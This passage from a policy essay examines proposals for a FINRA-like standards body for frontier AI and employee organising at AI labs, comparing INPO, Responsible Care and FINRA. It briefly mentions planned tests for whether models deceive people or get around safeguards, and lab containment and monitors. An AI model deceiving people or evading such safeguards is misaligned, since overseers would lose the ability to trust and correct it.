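If the examiners find a violation, most firms settle. Those that refuse can have a hearing before a panel that normally includes two people from the industry. They can then appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court. FINRA publishes its disciplinary actions, and anyone can look up a broker's record online. Its largest fine was $57 million, which the trading app Robinhood paid in 2021 for misleading customers and for outages that locked them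 out of their accounts. The fine was around 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year, and the company also had to pay customers about $13 million.

Critics think FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

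A gap in an inspecting body's authority can matter as much as leniency. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage while he was running the largest known Ponzi scheme. The fraud was in his investment advisory business, over which FINRA said it had no authority.

FINRA also depends on the SEC to make its penalties lawful. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use government power without supervision. An AI body that wanted FINRA's power to keep a company out of the market would need a government agency to supervise it.

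### Hassabis's proposal and the stalled order

The proposal for an AI version followed a chaotic month for the labs. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call".

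On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on the United States to create a standards body modelled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of the funding, since the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and Hassabis told Axios that independent members should be the majority. He wanted the body to be running before the end of the year.

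The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a minimum score on each. Any model that reached those scores would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer let people download it. Less capable models, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, labs would volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write their own in secret, so that labs could not train models to pass them. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger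 became serious enough.

The idea quickly drew support, including from people who rarely agree. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulation, saw merit in it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), he favors a government agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day.

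The White House was already considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The proposal was meant to satisfy both technology companies, which found the government's interventions erratic, and Wall Street firms worried about AI-powered cyberattacks. The article left open how the regulator would test models, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

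Officials drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) noted in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August. At the same time, the White House was considering banning Chinese open models, a move that Nvidia and other technology companies opposed.

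*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by the Chinese journalist 李 that retells a report in The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. That opposition may also explain why the order lacked support within the administration. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

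### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

When Amodei publicly called on AI companies on 12 September to coordinate testing and auditing, the three companies were already talking, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. More detail about the Standards Authority emerged later that month. It would set rules for incident reports, certify auditors, and turn each lab's existing safety promises into specific practices. The last of these could be its most useful job, because many of the promises are too vague for an auditor to tell whether a lab has kept them.

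The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. 李 reports that some members thought CAISI lacked the resources and wanted to add further tests, but nobody had decided how to divide the work.

The people under discussion to lead it came mostly from politics and investment. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and the venture capitalist David Friedberg. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and then advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Possible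 scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The working group had not contacted everyone on the list, and some may no longer be candidates.

The Authority would decide which models count as frontier models. The first round of assessments was unlikely to include Meta or most developers of open models, though the rules could apply to them later if their models crossed the threshold. The companies had not decided how others could join.

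*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. In Congress that month, Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum for AI law and treat AI that improves itself as a distinct catastrophic risk.

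### How the plan compares

| | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who belongs** | Every operator of an American nuclear power plant | Members of the chemical trade association | Brokers who deal with the public, by law | Three founders; rules for others undecided |
| **Who inspects** | Its own staff and engineers from other utilities | Nobody at first, later outside auditors | Its own examiners | Outside auditors; its own testing still under discussion |
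| **What comes out** | A grade that other chief executives see | Self-assessments, later a certificate | Private findings and public disciplinary actions | Not announced |
| **What failure costs** | Embarrassment, higher premiums, trouble with the regulator | Loss of membership, in theory | Fines, suspension, exclusion from the trade | Not announced |
| **Government behind it** | The NRC can close a plant | No agency enforces the programme | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None |

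The labs' proposals so far are closer to Responsible Care after 2002 than to FINRA, which the labs took as their example. Outside auditors would check companies against standards that the companies had helped to write, and no law would require a lab to remain a member. Hassabis's version would have moved towards FINRA in its second stage, when an AI model would have to pass an assessment before it could be sold, but nobody can order that stage to begin without a government partner.

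The American electricity industry has already moved from voluntary to compulsory standards. Power companies set up a council in 1968 to keep the grid reliable, three years after a huge blackout in the north-east. Its standards were voluntary until another blackout cut off about 50 million people in 2003, and investigators found that companies had broken several of them. Congress then made the standards compulsory, with fines, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Kahn is therefore wrong to say that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee a self-regulatory organisation, and Congress has another model to copy. The timing is less encouraging, because the voluntary stage lasted almost four decades and ended only after a second disaster.

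INPO is a better guide than FINRA to how an inspection should work. A review 30 days before release would come too late to prevent accidents during a lab's own tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. An INPO-style team would visit while a lab was still building and using its models. It would watch how staff contain the models, ask what happened the last time an alarm went off, and check whether anyone on duty overnight had the authority to stop a run. Hassabis's framework covers security inside the lab, but only as a practice the body would encourage.

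AI labs would find it difficult to copy INPO's use of engineers from one company to inspect another. Utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could study a plant in Georgia without threatening anyone's sales. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions of dollars. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill faced the same problem when it recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, where companies compete and guard their technology. It advised keeping the institute separate from the industry's main lobby, the American Petroleum Institute, which then set up its own safety centre. The AI labs would probably need full-time inspectors who could not go straight back to a competitor.

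Grades could still work. With only three founders, each chief executive would know who had come last, and all three care about their reputations for safety. But a lab could leak a rival's bad grade to win customers, which a utility had little reason to do, so labs might press for grades too vague to embarrass anyone. Publishing the grades would remove the advantage of leaking them and let customers and insurers act on them too.

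Having so few members also makes expulsion hard to use. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms with little effect on itself, whereas the Standards Authority would lose a third of its founders and probably a large share of its budget. A lab that knew this could ignore the threat of expulsion. If antitrust law allowed it, the labs could reduce the problem by signing contracts at the start that let the Authority keep a large deposit from any lab that broke the rules. Nothing published so far suggests that they have considered this.

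Still, what happens to one lab affects the others to some extent. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June changed how OpenAI released its own. An accident at any of the three could lead to harsh laws for all of them, so each has some reason to want the others inspected. But they lack a steady regulator in the background. The government showed in June that it could stop a release overnight, but a lab cannot plan around an intervention that follows no published rule, and an inspector cannot credibly threaten to call for one.

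### The case for letting the labs start

Speed is the companies' best argument. They can sign an agreement and hire staff while Congress is still holding hearings, and they can change a test within weeks when a new model makes it useless. INPO opened nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have the dangerous abilities of today's strongest models, and worse ones. If he is even roughly right, a regulator that opens in 2029, however good, will be too late for the models that matter most.

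The labs also employ most of the people who know how to test these systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former chief AI officials from two federal agencies, also says this expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies. CAISI, the obvious public alternative, has had an unstable year. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency that rejects people for having worked at a frontier lab will have trouble hiring staff who know how these labs operate.

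The companies can also say that they asked for federal oversight and did not get it, which is a fair answer to anyone who accuses them of setting up the Authority simply to avoid regulation. But governments may still act, since California's proposals and the new FRONTIER Act both appeared within two months of the September reports. Legislators may be less willing to pass such measures if the labs can point to a body that already seems to be handling the problem. The labs could address the suspicion that they are avoiding regulation by asking Congress to take over the Authority's standards on a fixed date.

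### What the critics object to

Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory tests (quoted in Kahn). The September plan partly meets his request for audits but doesn't include the roadmap. Others reject the whole approach. Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan, and Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told the trade publication CIO that most technology companies lack the capacity to regulate themselves. The history of INPO suggests that these critics go too far, and that an industry can inspect itself well if somebody outside it can shut down a company that ignores the results.

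Inspectors also need access to the models they inspect. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that outside testers now get access only when a company agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. FINRA, by contrast, can demand a firm's records and bar those who refuse to hand them over. Unless the Authority's members give it a similar right in writing, a lab could refuse to let it inspect the model that worries the lab's own staff.

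Even auditors with full access would have to rely on a weak science of assessing models. The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that there is no settled way to assess a frontier model, and that a certificate can be out of date as soon as the company changes the system. An INPO inspector can compare a pump with the same pump at 50 other plants, but the Authority's auditors would often be judging something nobody had built before. They may therefore end up certifying procedures, as the chemical industry's auditors do, because procedures are easier to check.

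Other critics fear the Authority would be too strong. Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them", The Straits Times reported. Some people in the industry have similar worries about developers of open models, according to 李. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more weary than alarmed, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies mainly to have an answer when people worry about risk.

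The danger is not immediate for most small companies, because models below the threshold would be exempt, but it is greater for a company that is catching up. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic much sooner than many people had expected. A company in that position could suddenly face tests that its three largest competitors had designed around their own products, and costs that those competitors could more easily afford.

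Hassabis's framework calls for labs to work with the standards body on serious flaws found after release. Google can change a model that runs on its own servers, but the developer of an open model cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. A rule that required such repairs would amount to a ban on open release, even if that was not the intent. However, the inability to recall open models is also a good reason to test them more thoroughly before release. A body controlled only by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is badly placed to choose between these two strong arguments, because all three sell access to closed models and would gain from a strict rule.

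## Employees organising across AI companies

A lab depends on the people who build its models, even if it helps choose its own inspectors. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman came back and the board resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors left. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) cites the episode as a sign that employees of AI companies can significantly influence management.

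The OpenAI staff's threat to leave worked because almost all of them made it and Microsoft had offered to hire them all. They also had a financial incentive, since they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the deal. Employees who want a lab to slow down lack that incentive, and their financial interests usually favour the opposite.

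### What gives staff power and what weakens it

Google DeepMind's London researchers, some of whom are trying to form a union, are unusually hard to replace. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company is so worried about losing people that it has made no layoffs in years. Models also change so fast that a new recruit may still be learning one system when the next arrives. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes".

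Employees also know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as which tests a model failed and who wanted to release it anyway. Companies use contracts to keep this knowledge private. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after Vox exposed it. DeepMind's contract for researchers bars them from ever making negative remarks about the company. Liguori made the contract public when she resigned, and according to Steinhorn the company is now looking to amend the clause for existing staff.

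That is a real result for one person's resignation, but people who resign lose more than their shares. They no longer see the next set of test results and cannot vote in a union ballot. A commenter in *Unions for AI safety?*, an online discussion among people concerned with AI risk, pointed out that each departure also leaves fewer worried people at the company. Liguori and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, are both on the July list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*. Coxon's exit drew attention to AI safety (Perrigo, 2026, *The AI Tipping Point*), but it also left Anthropic with one fewer critic on its staff.

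The leverage may not last. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that tech workers have lost much of the power they held a few years ago, especially because of AI. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

### Open letters

Signing a letter takes a few minutes, and signing anonymously may carry little risk. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 letter that complained about confidentiality agreements, was riskier than most because it criticised the signatories' own employers. The Spokesman-Review counted 13 signatories, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

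VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* links the letter to the recent departures from OpenAI of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's team on controlling future superintelligent systems. The letter asked AI companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risks, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. Its most contentious request was that they not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

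This last request is narrower than it sounds, because a lab could let employees publish some confidential information without revealing how to build its models. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders separated trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. No frontier lab is known to have accepted all four requests, though OpenAI published its own policy on raising concerns later that year.

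Google's employees had learned in 2018 that a protest can end one company's involvement in a project without stopping the project. Thousands of them objected to Project Maven, in which Google helped the US military analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

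The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful use" of its models, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter published early in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to refuse as well. They thought the Pentagon was telling each company that its rivals were about to yield, a tactic they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

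The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* reported nearly 50 initial signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. By 10 March, Nolan put the total at nearly 900. The demands did not sway OpenAI's management. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in protest.

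Employees used the letter to tell executives what they wanted, but its central sentence began "We hope", which was much milder than the threat OpenAI's staff made in 2023. Still, the letter may have made further cooperation easier. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, later filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's suit against the government. During the dispute, more than 100 of Google's AI staff had written to Dean asking for the same limits as Anthropic's.

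*Pacing the Frontier* drew more signatures than either earlier letter and asked less of the companies. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 soon afterwards, so the totals in press reports differ mostly because of when the count was made. All but 18 of the first 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Mowshowitz remarked that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

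Of those first signatories, 267 were anonymous, and the list gave only their employers. The obvious way for organisers to check that someone works at a lab is to write to their work address, but this leaves a trace on the employer's system. The organisers evidently knew who some of the pseudonymous signatories were. Roon, an OpenAI employee well known online under that name, said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred the pseudonym. For the anonymous entries, readers have to trust the organisers. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

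The statement left open what the pacing tools should be, so people who disagreed about much else could sign it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the resulting institutions would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, although the statement was addressed to the government.

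The employees had asked the federal government for help because the companies could not coordinate alone. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few days earlier, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws had instead told the labs to work together on pacing themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

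### When the chief executive signs

Employees usually address open letters to their bosses, but *Pacing the Frontier* made its request to the US government instead. That allowed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to sign it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI to endorse it.

An engineer at Anthropic who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, which takes little courage. Signing may have taken more at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of how widely employees share the worry, but very weak evidence of how many would defy an employer over it.

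Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the bosses who had signed the statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." A lab can stop for a while. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. But a lab that stopped for a year would fall far behind its rivals, which is the problem the statement describes. Sinofsky's criticism applies better to steps that would not set a lab back much. For example, an executive who fears automated research could promise never to punish an employee who warns the public about it, without waiting for the US government to act.

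The statement proposed no rule that would favour anyone, but other critics still made the common charge that established companies use safety to keep out competitors. The test of that charge will be whether the signatories support rules that are as strict for their own companies as for newcomers.

The executives' support had advantages. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that agreement among bitter rivals was a warning worth attention. The support also gave cautious employees some protection. But it would be a poor foundation for a permanent staff organisation. American law forbids an employer to dominate or finance a body that deals with it on employees' behalf over pay and working conditions, because companies once set up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones.

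### Standing groups and the unions at Google

Several groups offer employees who are not in a union continuing help, which a letter does not provide if its signatories later get into trouble. The Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots network, teaches people in the industry how to organise. Psst, a non-profit for whistleblowers, lets them deposit information in an encrypted store, and its lawyers look for deposits that describe the same problem. An employee who would never come forward first can then learn that a colleague is also willing to come forward.

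Employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021 with the Communications Workers of America, a large American union. It admits contractors as well as direct employees, and members pay 1% of their earnings in dues. It started with a little over 200 members and later passed 1,000, in a company that employs well over 100,000 people. Alphabet has no duty to bargain with the union because the union has never shown that most employees support it. Members can still campaign, share information and pay for legal help.

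The union has won ballots among small groups of contractors. In 2023 a team in Texas that worked on YouTube Music voted for it by 41 to none. Google refused to bargain, arguing that the outsourcing firm Cognizant was the workers' employer, and they lost their jobs in early 2024 when the contract ended. Winning a vote evidently does little for workers whom a company can easily replace, so the campaign at DeepMind is a more interesting test.

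That campaign followed a series of letters. About 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, asked the company in May 2024 to give up military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In February 2025 Alphabet instead removed a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. They argued that the military could use a model for surveillance or autonomous weapons without Google's employees knowing if it ran on a secret network cut off from the internet, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. A Google spokeswoman said that month that the company was proud to support national security.

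On 12 November 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles disputes over union recognition, for a union ballot at Google DeepMind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, staff had concluded from earlier meetings that management was not taking them seriously. DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

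Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny gives about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 and describes this as the size of the London office. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure includes everyone in the office and the smaller one only the bargaining unit, the employees who would vote and whose terms the unions want to negotiate. Employees outside the unit may still join a union.

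The number could change again, because the committee decides who belongs in the bargaining unit when the two sides cannot agree. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) explains that British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reached that stage in October after a disagreement about managers. DeepMind employs many senior researchers who also lead teams, so a similar disagreement there would not be surprising.

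To win the ballot, the unions need more votes in favour than against. Previously, at least 40% of the whole unit also had to vote in favour, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that condition. In a unit of 1,000 people of whom 300 voted, 151 votes in favour would now be enough, whereas the old rule required 400. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half of the office will vote, which would make the result harder to play down.

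The same Act gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that in November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including the one at King's Cross in London. Organisers can now talk in person to people who would never answer a message about a union on the company's system.

Winning union recognition would not settle the employees' main demand. They want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that lets armies automate killing, and they intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays. British law compels employers to discuss only pay, hours and holidays, so DeepMind is broadly right about its legal obligations. But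 an employer may agree to discuss more, so the outcome would depend on how much trouble the staff could cause by refusing to cooperate.

It is uncertain whether DeepMind's organisers could lawfully strike over such a demand. British law protects strikes only in disputes that are mainly about employment matters. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid, and the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such work. DeepMind's organisers are asking for something very similar. The remark gives them only limited support, since a judge in the House of Lords warned in 1982 that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just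 by demanding a new contract term.

### What American law protects

Most employees of frontier AI companies work in the United States, where the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects workers who act together to improve their conditions, even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop in Baltimore. AI researchers who complained together about exhausting shifts before a release would have the same protection.

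The US National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors, whom it defines as people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. The courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. Many senior signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, such as vice-presidents and team leaders, would probably be unprotected, and they are often the people who know most about a decision to release a model. A researcher who directs only AI agents should not count as a supervisor, since the Act refers to authority over other employees.

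The Act gives much less protection to employees who object to a product. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that a North Carolina television station could fire technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets during a dispute with the station. The leaflets attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, refused to protect nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home to the state, because their concern was for the residents rather than their own working conditions.

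By that reasoning, a group of testers could safely complain that a rushed schedule made them work all weekend. Their legal position would be much weaker if they complained that the same schedule had left a model able to help someone make a virus. They might strengthen it by objecting to having to take part in the release, since their own duties are a working condition, but a court could easily decide that their real objection was to the release itself.

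A recognised union would face a related limit in bargaining. In 1981 the Supreme Court gave product type and design as examples of decisions that affect employment only indirectly. A lab could therefore refuse to discuss whether its next model should be an autonomous agent, though it would still have to discuss night shifts for the staff who monitor the model.

The California law that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents also protects some employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a catastrophic danger. A danger counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer who notices something alarming while training a model may not qualify. It does not protect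 employees who go to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, much as *A Right to Warn* had asked.

US federal whistleblower laws mostly cover lawbreaking in particular areas, such as securities fraud. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI employees who report serious dangers to the public even when nobody has broken a law. British law already comes closer to this by protecting workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report. DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism could not lawfully have stopped a London researcher from reporting such a danger to the right regulator, though a worker who goes straight to the press must meet stricter conditions.

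These laws all protect people who speak out, but an engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous system has little protection unless they can cite something like a professional licence.

### Whether unions would make AI safer

The case for a union is that it offers what employees' other efforts have lacked. A union has paid staff who keep working after the signatures are collected, and money for lawyers when a company fires someone. Its members can also threaten to stop work together, so nobody has to give up a career alone. Labs worry that agreeing to pause could breach antitrust law, but that law largely exempts unions that act on their own in their members' interests. DeepMind's organisers hope that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will follow their example. If they did, a lab's management could no longer assume that a rival would do any work its own staff refused.

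American tech workers have little experience of organising. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of people in computer and mathematical occupations belong to unions, compared with 10% of all workers. One DeepMind employee thought that American colleagues worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a movement in the US. The employee also considered Anthropic's staff unusually devoted to Amodei, but said that some were becoming interested in organising, partly because they feared that changes in the company's governance would concentrate power.

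A union serves its members, and AI employees may want their companies to go faster. Their shares gain value when their company pulls ahead, and many joined because they find the work exciting. According to figures Mowshowitz reproduced, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* made up only about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division. People who did not sign may still have agreed with it, and the total includes sales and office staff. Even so, nobody can assume a majority would vote to delay a model.

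A participant in *Unions for AI safety?* replied that they knew of no union that had made acceleration its priority. This is only slightly reassuring, because few unions have had the opportunity. American construction unions have campaigned for oil pipelines that environmentalists opposed, because pipelines create jobs. Another participant observed that workers often fight for their own safety but much more rarely over harm to others, such as air pollution. The chemical companies likewise cut accidents in their own plants more readily than pollution outside them. A catastrophe would hurt a lab's employees along with everyone else, so they may find it easy to leave its prevention to others.

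The same participant also warned that if managers come to think safety-minded people slow the company down, recruiters will screen them out. American law forbids an employer to reject applicants for supporting a union, but it does not generally stop a lab from rejecting them for thinking that AI is moving too fast. Screening would lose labs good candidates, because few people can do the work and many of the best are worried. That loss would matter less as AI systems took over more research. Worried employees are also unevenly spread across labs. Only about 2% of the staff of Google's AI division had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening of its first day, roughly a fifth of Anthropic's share. Screening would widen such differences and leave a union weakest at the labs that most needed one.

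Employees' private interests and public safety coincide on one issue, the automation of AI research, which is the subject of *Pacing the Frontier*. A lab that automates this research takes its researchers' jobs and, by the researchers' own account, risks losing control of the result. Film and television writers faced a milder threat to their jobs in 2023, when a strike of almost five months won limits on how American studios could use AI to replace their work. A researchers' union could seek similar limits, such as a rule that a person must review each major change that an AI system makes to its successor. In 1964 the US Supreme Court required a manufacturer to bargain before it replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's, so a union could argue that the law obliges a lab to discuss automation, though it would have to do so while the lab still needed its members.

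## Who may join and who holds the votes

A researchers' union would admit people according to where they work and give each of them one vote. Other bodies can admit people or companies, accept every applicant or select a few, and give votes to all members, some or none. These choices affect what a body can do. Member companies can sign contracts and promise money, which employees usually can't do on their employer's behalf. A body that anyone can join hears more objections than a small club, but it can't safely share secrets with its members.

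### People instead of companies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986, has written many of the standards that computers use to exchange data, including the encryption that protects web traffic. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join its mailing lists, criticise a draft or write a competing one. People take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time.

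The IETF adopts standards by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. The chair of each working group judges whether the group has reached it, which requires that the group has answered every serious technical objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. At meetings the chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum roughly shows how much support the proposal has, but one person with a good, unanswered objection can still hold up a popular proposal. Anyone who thinks the chair misjudged the consensus can appeal.

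This method makes it hard to pack a meeting. Pete Resnick, an engineer then at Qualcomm, explained in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) that five people could have rough consensus against a hundred if the hundred were newcomers who added no technical argument. Under such a rule, the steel companies that packed the vote against plastic conduit would have gained much less. The IETF also limits employers' influence over who leads it. A committee chooses most of the leaders. Its ten voting members are drawn by lot from volunteers who attend regularly, and no more than two may work for the same company.

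Employers still matter, because standards work means reading hundreds of messages and often flying to meetings three times a year. People whose companies pay for this do much of the work. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how many came from companies during the 1990s and early 2000s. Working groups with more company participants took longer to agree on standards. Simcoe found no such delay for documents that only gave information, which suggests companies were fighting over rules that affected their products. The delay also suggests no single company could easily get its way.

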